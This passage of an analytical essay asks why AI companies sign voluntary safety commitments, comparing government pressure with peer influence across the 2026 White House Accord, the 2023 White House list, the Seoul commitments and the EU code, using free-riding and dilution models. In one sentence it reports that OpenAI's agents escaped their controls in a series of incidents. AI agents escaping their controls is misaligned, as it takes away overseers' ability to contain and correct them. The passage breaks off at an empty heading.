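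Trump's lunch on 29 September had 31 guests, including his chief of staff, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*. Six executives signed the Accord with Trump: Zuckerberg, Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump posted it online late that day.

The signatories committed in a one-page document to monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and for models that break into computer systems without authorization. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each check that the monitoring worked, and a board committee would review their findings. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the text imposes no penalties, puts no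 federal agency in charge of compliance and doesn't specify what an auditor must test.

Much about this episode fits the view that government pressure, not the list, explains the signatures. The president had set the date for all six companies, and several had a serious problem in common. Since July, OpenAI had had a series of incidents in which its AI agents escaped their controls, and the day before the lunch it canceled the release of a new model that had not met its safety standards. According to AI Central, the FTC's chairman was at the lunch, and the agency disclosed its investigation the next day, after weeks of work. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expected investigators to compel testimony from executives. It isn't clear how much the executives knew about the investigation when they signed.

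The promises also seem to have required fairly little new work. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously committed to them. AI Central claims that every signatory already had all four layers in place, but this is probably an exaggeration, because two months later the companies were still setting a deadline for hiring an external auditor. Even so, a lab that already had a safety team and used outside evaluators had less to lose by signing alone than one starting from nothing.

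### Microsoft and Amazon

Hindustan Times did not report why Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos left the lunch without signing, and neither company appears to have explained this publicly. It is also unclear whether either man had received Zuckerberg's draft beforehand.

General hostility to outside scrutiny probably does not explain why Microsoft stayed out of the White House's September proposal. Business Today's *‘If it’s not under human control, it’s not worth pursuing’* reported that earlier that month Nadella had welcomed "deliberate pacing" of AI development and supported embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. A Fortune headline also names Microsoft among the companies that reviewed the testing framework in August. If everyone at the August meeting agreed to the framework, as Nolan reports, then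 Microsoft had accepted another White House proposal the month before.

Neither view easily explains why Nadella and Bezos didn't sign. They had the same invitation to lunch as the six who did, so an invitation from the president can't have been enough by itself. They could also see better than most that several of their main competitors were signing, and that wasn't enough either. The government explanation could still hold if the signatories had an advantage that these two companies lacked, but nobody has yet identified one.

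### The December meeting

The administration's AI task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the White House named the original six, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. There is no sign that anyone else had joined in the 65 days since the lunch.

The meeting set firm deadlines, which the Accord had lacked. CNA (2026) reported that each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December, form an internal team and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

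Those 65 days were the first period in which a published count could have influenced anyone. The total of six was public, the press had named prominent companies that had not joined, and Zuckerberg had described the text as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". If the count had strongly influenced the remaining companies, at least one of the other lunch guests might have joined by December.

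This is only weak evidence against a bandwagon effect. Nine weeks is a short time for a large company to review even a one-page text, and the coverage includes no mention of a procedure for joining late. Some companies may also have doubted that the Accord was meant for them. Crowell & Moring note that it is written in the name of everyone who trains or deploys frontier models, including many businesses that use other companies' systems. They leave open whether those businesses will adopt it. The new deadlines might also deter newcomers if the White House expects them to meet the same dates.

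The list of signatories did not grow after September, although official pressure on AI companies continued through the FTC investigation and the new task force. This makes it harder to attribute the pause simply to the White House not having held a second signing ceremony. Those who believe that governments cause signatures can always reply that the pressure was too weak or fell on the wrong companies. To make their explanation testable, they have to specify in advance which companies are under pressure and when. The explanation would gain support if several companies joined together at a second White House event, and lose support if a company joined with no new invitation or benefit.

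### Whether recruitment by a rival is peer influence

No public count existed when the six companies signed the Accord, so companies can reach agreement without one. They may still have relied on private information about one another. Suppose each was willing to sign only if the other five did. Someone who spoke to them all could have collected six conditional promises before the lunch, and all six would have signed on the day. The lunch would have looked the same if each had been willing to sign alone. This is the reflection problem again, and it is harder to resolve here because all six signed on a single date and there was no published list.

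American courts face a similar problem in antitrust cases, where parallel behavior by competitors is not enough to prove they had an agreement. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Those suits are not about the Accord, but if the companies have to hand over internal messages, the messages might show whether executives asked who else was taking part before they decided.

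Supporters of the bandwagon view can claim the Accord as evidence too, since the head of one signatory drafted the text and the head of another recruited for it. On this account, companies joined mainly because competitors persuaded them, rather than because they were obeying a government.

The reply is right about who took the initiative, but a rival's recruitment could have worked in several ways, and little is publicly known about what Huang told the others. He may have told them that Meta and Nvidia were signing, in which case the names of the other signatories mattered to them, but the public count could not have, because no list had been published yet. He may have argued that the text was harmless, which would be peer influence unrelated to who had signed. Nvidia supplies chips to several of the labs, so some executives might have preferred not to disappoint him. Or he may have told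 them that the president wanted an agreement, in which case he was passing on the government's request.

If labs wanted to know which rivals had joined, a sponsor should ask one or two of the most important companies to call the others before the announcement. Publicizing a high total in a press release would come too late to help win the first signatures, and there is no evidence so far from the Accord that it helps win later ones.

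The government's influence is also hard to separate from the recruiters'. Zuckerberg wanted the principles ready before the next meeting with Trump, so that meeting set the companies' deadline, and officials influenced the wording. Both causes may have been necessary. In the hypothetical example, a government advantage worth 2 units reduced the lab's threshold from four other signatories to two, so it still would not sign alone. If the real labs were in that position, the lunch would have reduced the number of rival signatories each one needed, and Huang's calls would have recruited those rivals.

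## How a longer list can weaken the reason to join

If four labs have signed a commitment and now do what a fifth lab hoped they would, the fifth has less to gain by signing and may free-ride instead. A longer list may also put off a careful lab if so many careless labs have signed that a signature no longer impresses anyone.

### Why a successful list can stop growing

The economist Scott Barrett studied free-riding on environmental treaties. Nobody can force a country to join a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a simpler version of the argument that needs only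 arithmetic.

A simple example has six identical labs. A lab that holds back, such as by developing new models more slowly, loses 1 unit. Its restraint also gives every lab, itself included, 0.3 units, perhaps by lowering the risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. No lab would hold back alone, since it would lose 1 unit and gain only 0.3. If all six held back, each would lose 1 unit and gain 1.8, leaving it 0.8 ahead.

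In Barrett's model, parties first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whether to go ahead, based on what is best for them as a group. Three labs would not go ahead, because each would give up 1 unit and get back 0.9. Four labs would, because each would get back 1.2, a net gain of 0.2.

| Other labs that have signed | What a lab gets if it signs | What it gets if it stays out |
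|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

A lab that sees three other signatures is pivotal, because its decision settles whether the agreement works. It signs because it gets 0.2 units with the agreement and nothing without it. It stays because if it left, the other three would stop holding back and everyone would get 0. A fifth lab would get 0.5 by signing but 1.2 by staying out, since the agreement already works without it. The list therefore stops at four, and the two labs outside it each get six times as much as a signatory.

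Barrett's general rule is that the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above what a lab gives up by restraining itself divided by what its restraint is worth to each of the others (here 1/0.3, or 3.3, which gives four). An awkward consequence is that fewer labs would sign if each lab's restraint were worth more to the others, because fewer would be enough to make an agreement worthwhile.

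| Benefit to every lab from each lab's restraint | Labs that sign | Total gain from their agreement | Total gain if all six held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 5.2 | 15.6 |

A complete list therefore doesn't prove that a commitment matters. It may mean that the total gain is small, as in the table's top row, or that signatories would have acted anyway. Barrett gives the example of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The benefits of banning them were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country acted.

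If the six labs in the model choose in turn, the first two refuse and the last four sign. The first two can safely refuse because enough labs remain to form an agreement without them. The third cannot, because the agreement now needs all four remaining labs. A lab that wants to free-ride therefore gains by announcing its refusal early. The 2023 White House list, which began with most of the leading labs, grew in roughly the opposite order, so either there was little free-riding or the promises required little of those labs.

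### Why two examples with four signatories give opposite answers

In the earlier example of a lab with five rivals, a longer list had the opposite effect. The lab signed once four rivals had, because each new signature reduced the sales it would lose. In Barrett's model, everyone benefits from restraint, and the cost stays the same however many others sign.

The earlier example also left out the sales a lab could gain by not signing, which strengthen the case for free-riding. If a signatory loses 1 unit of sales to each rival that stays out, those rivals presumably gain the sales. With four rivals on the list, the lab would come out 1 unit ahead by signing, but staying out could bring it 4 units, one from each signatory. With no rivals on the list, it would lose 3 units by signing and nothing by staying out. However many rivals had signed, signing would leave it 3 units worse off than refusing.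 A lab that counted these gains would never sign unless it expected its refusal to make others abandon the commitment.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing labs, suggests that the gains from getting ahead of competitors are important. It finds that impatience and each lab's disregard for the risk it imposes on others don't fully explain how fast racing labs develop, and that a contest for a prize explains the rest. If the prize is commercial leadership, the last lab that hasn't joined could have the strongest reason to stay out, because every serious competitor would have slowed down.

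However, Barrett's result depends on a threat that AI labs may be unable to make. A lab considering leaving must believe that the other three would stop holding back if it left. If it expects them to continue, perhaps because their leaders think the risk is too serious, it gets 0.9 units by leaving instead of 0.2 by staying. Labs that would hold back unconditionally are thus the easiest to exploit. Anthropic's decision to make a pause depend partly on its lead over competitors is closer to the threat that Barrett's result requires, though it may look like a weaker promise.

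Barrett warned against assuming that firms behave like countries. Firms that can legally cooperate can sign a contract that courts will enforce, so their agreement need not be self-enforcing. But if the law forbids cooperation, they may be unable to negotiate openly, and it is less plausible that they would choose what is best for the group. AI labs could well have the second problem, given the antitrust suits that some AI companies already face.

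The labs in the example are also identical, unlike real ones. Four small developers that slowed down would do little for safety if the two most advanced labs continued at full speed. The number four is only an illustration, and a real agreement might need two particular labs and hardly depend on the rest. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons (2020)* favors agreements among small groups, such as individual research labs, over a single set of principles for everyone, because group size strongly affected cooperation in its results. It adds that voluntary participation may help cooperation spread, so it only partly supports the free-riding argument.

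### Which AI commitments invite free-riding

Slowing the development of more capable AI systems fits Barrett's model best. A lab that slows down loses time and possibly customers. If the delay gives safety researchers time to catch up or prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, including labs that did not slow down.

Publishing a safety framework is different. It takes staff time, but much of the benefit, such as the trust of customers and officials, goes to the company that publishes. Rivals can copy the document, but that gives them little reason not to publish their own. Sharing information about risks also benefits those who take part, provided that only members receive it.

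Testing a model before release falls somewhere in between. Most of the benefit probably goes to the lab that avoids an accident, but its competitors gain too if the public tends to blame the whole industry. In the Seoul commitments, the published frameworks offer rivals little to free-ride on, while the promise to hold back models that are too risky could one day mean a costly delay. As long as no lab has had to hold back a model because of that promise, a developer that hasn't signed has little restraint to exploit.

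Free-riding also seems a poor explanation for why nobody had joined the six signatories of the White House Accord by December 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers a voluntary industry accord that, like the White House text, sets no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop AI. In its model, such an accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much of its computing power to use for research. A company outside the Accord therefore benefits little from the signatories' restraint, at least on speed. Microsoft and Amazon presumably had some other reason not to sign.

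### When slowing down serves a lab's own interest

Even an agreement to slow down can avoid free-riding, because a disaster could also ruin the lab that causes it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of these safeguards, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

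When this risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, a situation where neither firm gains by changing its behavior. When the risk is high, restraint replaces racing as the equilibrium, and a firm in the lead pauses at some point while the one behind tries to catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both favor restraint.

For the six labs, a high risk would mean that a lab's restraint is worth more than 1 unit to the lab itself. The lab would then hold back whatever the others did, so it would have no reason to free-ride. At intermediate risk, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A signature that persuaded one firm that its rival would hold back could then move both from racing to restraint, which fits the bandwagon view better than the free-riding one.

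It isn't clear how far this applies to a longer list, because the model has only two firms. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that dilemmas with two players are very different from those with three. When there are only two firms, each can see exactly whom to blame and whom to respond to. Labs may also disagree about the size of the risk. If four labs thought it was high and signed, but two thought it was low, the two would keep racing, and the others' commitment would make racing more profitable.

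Firms also need to know what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The published list names the labs that promised to slow down, but it would not reveal a model that one of them was keeping secret.

### Dilution

Signing benefits a careful company partly by showing customers and officials that it is careful. This works only if careless companies don't sign too. Suppose five companies on a list each keep 80 percent of their promises, and outsiders, who can't check each company, judge them all by the average. If five companies that each keep 40 percent of their promises then join, the average falls to 60 percent. A careful newcomer would now get less credit for signing than before the list doubled.

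Careless companies can still gain from joining a diluted list. A company that keeps 40 percent of its promises is better off on a list whose members keep 60 percent on average than on its own. The list can therefore become less attractive to the companies its sponsor most wants and more attractive to those that benefit from the others' reputation. The number of signatories might keep growing for some time while this happens.

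Dilution weakens the reason to join only if weak performers sign and careful companies respond by staying away or leaving. There is good evidence that weak performers sign, but much less that careful companies respond this way.

The best-known case is Responsible Care, whose six codes set out more than 100 management practices for members of the American chemical industry's trade association. The codes did not specify how much pollution firms had to cut, and each firm set its own targets and reported its own progress. One of the association's board members described this approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

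In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities from about 1,500 firms reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does far more damage than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect from its size and branch of the industry. This showed whether a firm was unusually dirty or merely made products that cause a lot of pollution.

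Firms were more likely to be members if they had higher emissions than comparable firms, operated in dirtier branches of the industry, were larger, concentrated on chemicals or had well-known names. King and Lenox also found no evidence that members reduced their emissions faster than non-members. They suggest that a standard of this kind can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes firms look alike and gives poor performers some protection if they have an accident or face a lawsuit.

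Barnett and King's share-price study suggests that investors nonetheless found the program reassuring. But the program covered more than emissions, so a firm could have become better at preventing explosions without releasing fewer toxic chemicals.

Responsible Care's membership rose from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, but the firms that entered or left were much like those already there. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join, or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations. This is evidence against the claim that dilution drives careful companies away, but it isn't conclusive, because a firm that left Responsible Care also had to give up its membership of the trade association, which it may have valued for other reasons. An AI company that withdrew from a list of signatories would usually lose much less.

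A study of another program, the US Climate Challenge, did find a difference between early and late joiners. In this voluntary environmental program, firms that joined near the start were more likely to cooperate substantively, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009, *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*). The study attributes this to the different pressures the two groups faced.

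If this pattern applied to AI companies, the bandwagon effect could lead to dilution. Early signatures would put pressure on the remaining companies, and some would sign to relieve it and then do as little as possible. Their signatures would raise the total but make signing weaker evidence that a company takes the commitments seriously, and a sponsor that looked only at the total would mistake this for success.

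### How the signatories of the White House commitments scored

The closest evidence on AI companies comes from the 2023 White House list. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. Two of them scored each company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

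The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, 13 percent. Companies that signed earlier generally did better:

| Signed | Companies | Average score | Average for the whole list so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% | 53.3% |

The last column combines the group averages, using scores from the end of 2024 throughout. As the list grew from seven companies to 16, the average signatory's score fell by almost 16 percentage points, which is the pattern dilution would produce.

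The later companies' lower scores may have little to do with when they signed, so they don't establish that those companies signed for show. Six of the seven earliest signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, by the end of 2024, and they averaged 74.4 percent. The seventh, Inflection, did not belong and scored 36.7 percent, below the September group's average. One company isn't enough to settle the question, but Inflection's score was much more like a late signatory's than like those of the other early signatories.

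Differences between the companies' businesses could explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues note that the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, is inappropriate for companies that largely don't develop models. But companies without audio or image models automatically met the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, so a poor fit raised some scores and lowered others. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the July companies already did. They doubt that the earlier group's extra time explains much, since both 2023 groups had more than 15 months before the scoring; Apple, by contrast, had about five.

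The text also changed between the two rounds. The July 2023 wording covered models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company well behind the leaders could have signed it without promising anything about its next model. In September, the White House added a comparison with each company's own best model.

Disclosure is another possible explanation. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public documentation from the company itself, even if it was doing the work in private. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, a July signatory, scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may have kept quiet because describing their defenses could help an attacker. Leading labs publish long reports on their new models anyway, which probably gives them an advantage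 in a study of public documents.

Membership of the forum also raised some scores directly. One indicator is whether a company takes part in a body that shares information about risks, and most of the seven companies that met it did so through the forum. The forum has also published technical reports that help its members carry out voluntary commitments. Its members may have scored well partly because of this help, rather than mainly because of their sincerity or when they signed.

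Differences in business and disclosure therefore seem a better explanation than insincerity, though the scores can't rule insincerity out. It would help to compare companies only on the promises that apply to them, which other researchers could do because Wang and colleagues published every score with its justification. It would be harder to learn what the companies would have done without signing, since the study has no scores from before July 2023.

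Dilution can happen even if every company signs in good faith. A customer who wants to know whether a company protects its models learns little from its signature if 11 of 16 signatories disclose nothing on the subject, whatever their reasons. There is no proof that this deters careful companies. Apple signed after the eight lower-scoring companies had joined, although its own score was not high. And nobody had these scores when the companies decided whether to join, so a careful company could only have guessed how much its signature would be worth.

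### Whether monitoring and expulsion protect a list

Supporters of voluntary commitments can reply that dilution is a flaw in how sponsors run their lists and has little to do with length. A list could grow without losing its value if outsiders could see which signatories kept their promises, or if the sponsor removed those that did not. A careful company might prefer a long, audited list to a short, unaudited one.

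The American nuclear industry comes closer to this than the chemical industry did. According to King and Lenox, its program required outside verification, and its association twice gave its plant assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The chemical association had a policy of expelling firms that persistently violated its codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the chemical industry's response that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification.

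Wang and colleagues propose a milder approach for AI companies, with precise promises tailored to what each kind of company does and evidence that the public can check. Six months after signing, a company might have to publish a report on what it had done to fulfill each commitment. These changes would solve much of the problem with their own scores, which make it hard to tell whether a company broke a promise or the promise didn't suit it. The outside auditors that the Accord requires could also help, but only if customers and officials learn the results. If audits were private and failure carried no penalty, outsiders would still judge every signatory by the group's average.

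Stricter rules would probably make lists shorter, at least at first. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* mentions research suggesting that burdens on members can discourage free-riders, and a demanding audit is such a burden. But a government that advertises its number of signatories has little incentive to expel one, since that would draw attention to a shrinking list. Antitrust law may also limit how competitors can punish each other, which King and Lenox give as one reason for the chemical association's weak enforcement.

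Monitoring is less effective against free-riding. Barrett's model already assumes that everyone can see what the others do and that every signatory keeps its word, and still only four sign. Monitoring may be necessary to keep those four in the agreement, but it gives a fifth lab no reason to join. Expelling members can't help either, because the free-riders never signed.

A penalty for staying out can help. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members. Barrett explains that under such sanctions, each country prefers to join once enough others have, because it would otherwise lose access to many trading partners. A longer list then strengthens the reason to join. A comparable rule for AI might stop signatories from buying chips or cloud computing from companies that had not signed, or let governments buy AI systems only from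 signatories. A lab that joined under such a rule would be responding to the length of the list, but its commitment would be hard to call voluntary.

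## What the order of AI companies' signatures shows

If companies sign because others have, new signatures should come soon after those of close competitors, on whatever days the new signatories finish deciding. The list should also grow faster as it gets longer, and a prominent refusal should make some companies hesitate. If companies sign because of governments instead, signatures should cluster around official events and deadlines, most new signatories should be companies the sponsoring government can influence, and the list should stop growing once officials turn to something else.

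The White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the European code of 2025 are all old enough to compare with these predictions. But sponsors choose when to publish the signatures, which makes the comparison harder. Eight companies might decide one at a time over two months, each watching the others, while officials hold the signatures for a single ceremony. Outsiders would see eight signatures on one day and conclude that the ceremony produced them. Signatures published together are therefore weaker evidence of government influence than they appear to be.

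### The White House list, 2023 to 2024

Officials had been in contact with the leading companies for months before the first American list of signatories appeared. In April 2023 the White House's chief cyber adviser, Anne Neuberger, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies, and around the same time she urged companies to consider watermarking AI-generated content, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. In May the president and vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to an administration fact sheet reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). All four companies signed on 21 July, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, and the text included a promise on watermarks.

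None of the seven companies had a published count to respond to, though they may well have known about one another. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* described the process as "coordinated by the White House". Meta's president Nick Clegg welcomed "this White House-led process" and said that Meta was pleased to make the commitments "alongside others in the sector". He did not indicate whether the government or the other companies had mattered to Meta's decision.

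The September group is a better test because its members could see the July list. White House officials had hoped the list would attract others. Before the July announcement, officials would not confirm to reporters that more companies would join, but one expected other companies to see that they too had an obligation to meet the standards, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023).

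Eight more companies signed 53 days later, on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They signed at another White House meeting, this time with the commerce secretary and the president's chief of staff. The White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the administration had "secured a second round" of commitments. That wording suggests officials did at least some of the recruiting, but neither they nor the companies appear to have explained who approached whom.

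The companies had other reasons to want good relations with Washington that week. The administration was drafting an executive order on AI, and executives from several large developers were due at a closed-door Senate forum the next day. NPR's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge" to government action. On the day Nvidia signed, its chief scientist testified about AI legislation to a Senate subcommittee, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was going to the forum. A company in that position could have found signing useful even if nobody had signed in July.

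There are some signs that the July signatories influenced later ones. Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) described the new signatures as "growing industry momentum", and NVIDIA named all seven July signatories when it announced its own support. But Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, credited the government with the momentum rather than the earlier signatories, telling Axios that "we need that momentum from the White House" to advance its initiatives.

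Adobe also had a business reason to sign. It already led an industry project on identifying where digital content comes from, and one of the eight commitments asks companies to develop ways of doing this for AI-generated audio and images. If competitors did the same, Adobe's work would become more valuable. Adobe therefore had a reason to want more companies to sign, but this doesn't mean that the earlier signatories persuaded it to join.

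### The change of scope

In July, the commitments covered only models more capable than any already on the market, such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded any new system no more capable than GPT-4. By September, the White House had changed the scope to models more capable than the signing company's own best model.

Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 on some measure of ability, and a smaller company's best model scores 40. If the smaller company then releases a model that scores 60, the September text covers it but the July text doesn't. The two rules are the same for the company with the leading model. The change affects five of the eight commitments, since those on testing, security, rewards for finding flaws, labeling and public reporting refer to models or systems "within scope".

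Most of the September companies accepted wording that demanded more of them than the July text would have. This is some evidence that they didn't only want their names on a fashionable list, but it is not strong, because Wang and colleagues later gave them low scores.

Other edits made the text easier to accept. The White House added that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. The promises on testing and sharing information now applied only "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". That qualification would presumably matter to companies such as Salesforce and Palantir, which handle other organizations' data under contract.

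So officials had probably discussed the wording with at least some of the newcomers, or had anticipated their objections. Both the wording and the list of signatories changed between July and September, so a company that objected to the first text might have signed the second because it suited its business better.

Both texts also avoided the companies' disagreement over whether to make model weights public. Companies promised to release weights "only when intended", and Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text gave no details on how companies should decide this. Meta could therefore continue to publish some of its models for anyone to download, while companies that opposed this signed the same document. A list of signatories can become long partly because the sponsor has left out terms that would have stopped companies from signing.

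### Apple's late signature

The number of signatories stayed at 15 for over ten months before the White House announced on 26 July 2024 that Apple had signed (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). A rise in the count therefore can't explain why Apple signed when it did.

Apple's own business had changed before it signed, as it had presented Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in June. In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant* (2024), Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, called the signature a "natural outgrowth" of that launch. He had an interest in presenting the commitments as widely accepted, and the article contains no explanation from Apple, but the timing supports his explanation.

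The list may still have mattered. Before June 2024, few people would have called Apple a holdout, because it had no prominent generative AI product. Once it had one, journalists could compare it with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, all of which had signed. On this account, people expected Apple to sign because those companies had, and the launch determined when it did. The government also had a reason to announce the signature in July, when it was reporting its progress 270 days after the executive order.

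If a company launched a major AI product and stayed off the list for a year without being criticized, that would suggest the existing signatures exerted little pressure. Apple's case doesn't show which explanation is right, because the launch, the expectations and the government's interest all came at the same time.

The list still had 16 names when Wang and colleagues published their scores in August 2025. By then Trump had succeeded Biden as president and his administration had rescinded the executive order, though nobody had canceled the companies' commitments. The list therefore stopped growing when its sponsor left office, as the government explanation predicts. But a company that wanted to join in 2025 may have found nobody in Washington interested in accepting its signature, so the lack of new names isn't good evidence that the existing ones had stopped attracting companies.

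### Seoul and the companies that had already promised

All 16 of the first Seoul signatures became public on the opening day of the summit in May 2024. As with the first White House group, none of these companies could have responded to a published count for the same list. But they could see the White House list, which had 15 names by then.

Computer Weekly named 13 of the 16 Seoul signatories. Eight of those had already signed in Washington: Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and Cohere. The Seoul text repeats several promises from the Washington text in very similar words: internal and external testing, protection for unreleased model weights, rewards for outsiders who find vulnerabilities, research on risks to society, and the use of AI to address major world problems.

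The best explanation for why these companies signed the Seoul commitments may be that they had already signed the Washington ones. A company that has already accepted five of the promises has less to review and would have to explain why it was now refusing them. This would make the two lists of signatories similar even if no company followed another. But the Seoul commitments also added burdens, notably the safety frameworks and the promise to hold back models that are too risky, so the earlier signature isn't a complete explanation.

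The other five companies that Computer Weekly named were Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI, Naver and Zhipu.ai. Samsung and Naver are South Korean, and South Korea's government was one of the two behind the commitments. We would expect this if companies respond to officials who can reach them. It fits the bandwagon view less well, since Samsung and Naver could have announced similar promises at any point after July 2023. But the White House had presented its list as a list of American companies, so they may not have thought they could join.

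The four later names were on the British government's page by 7 February 2025, almost nine months after the summit. The companies may have agreed earlier, possibly at different times.

The next AI summit also took place in February 2025, in Paris. The original 16 companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks before it, which gave officials a reason to contact companies and journalists a reason to check which had published. A company that signed in the months before Paris could have been responding to the 16 names or to preparations for the summit. The list then stopped growing at 20 names. If a longer list were more attractive, 20 names should have attracted more companies than 16 did, unless every company willing to accept the text had already signed.

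### What the European code offered

Companies had a much clearer incentive to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and the legal duties it helps companies meet began to apply on 2 August. The Commission set no deadline for signing but asked companies that already had models to sign before 1 August (European Commission, 2025).

The Commission would focus its enforcement on whether signatories were following the code, and would treat a signatory that had not implemented everything immediately as acting in good faith. A company that didn't sign would have to report its own measures and explain how they satisfied the law, for instance by comparing them one by one with the code. It could also expect more requests for information and for access to its models to evaluate them.

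These benefits don't depend on how many others sign. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories expected smaller fines. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million.

The number of signatories could still have influenced companies that wanted these legal benefits, because it could change how valuable the benefits were. Suppose the Commission had enough staff for 12 detailed inquiries a year into companies that had not signed. With six such companies, each would face two inquiries on average. With only one, it might face all 12. A company could then have a legal reason to avoid being the only one that had not signed, even if it cared nothing about its reputation. This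 example is hypothetical, and the Commission did not describe its plans this way.

### Three weeks in July 2025

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 July | The Commission publishes the code |
| By 18 July | OpenAI has said that it will sign once the code is ready |
| 18 July | Meta refuses to sign |
| 30 July | Google announces that it will sign |
| 1 August | The Commission publishes the first list, with about 26 companies |
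| 2 August | The legal duties begin to apply |

The first list included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The order in which their commitments became public is only a rough guide to the order in which they decided to sign, because a company could sign the form without issuing a statement.

The official count can't have persuaded any of these companies to sign, because the Commission published it after the date it had asked them to sign by. They could have influenced one another only through announcements and private contact. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* describes OpenAI's early promise to sign as depending on the text being ready, not on who else would sign.

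Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and that Meta shared the concerns of European companies whose chief executives had criticized the rules. If companies strongly influence one another, a refusal by one of the largest developers should have encouraged at least some others to refuse, but most of Meta's main competitors signed within two weeks.

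The partial exception is xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter and chose to prove by other means that it met the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. This looks more like a judgment about the content of each chapter than an attempt to match OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed all three, or Meta, which signed none. xAI may also have thought one chapter was the least it could sign without being grouped with Meta in news coverage.

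### Google's reference to other companies

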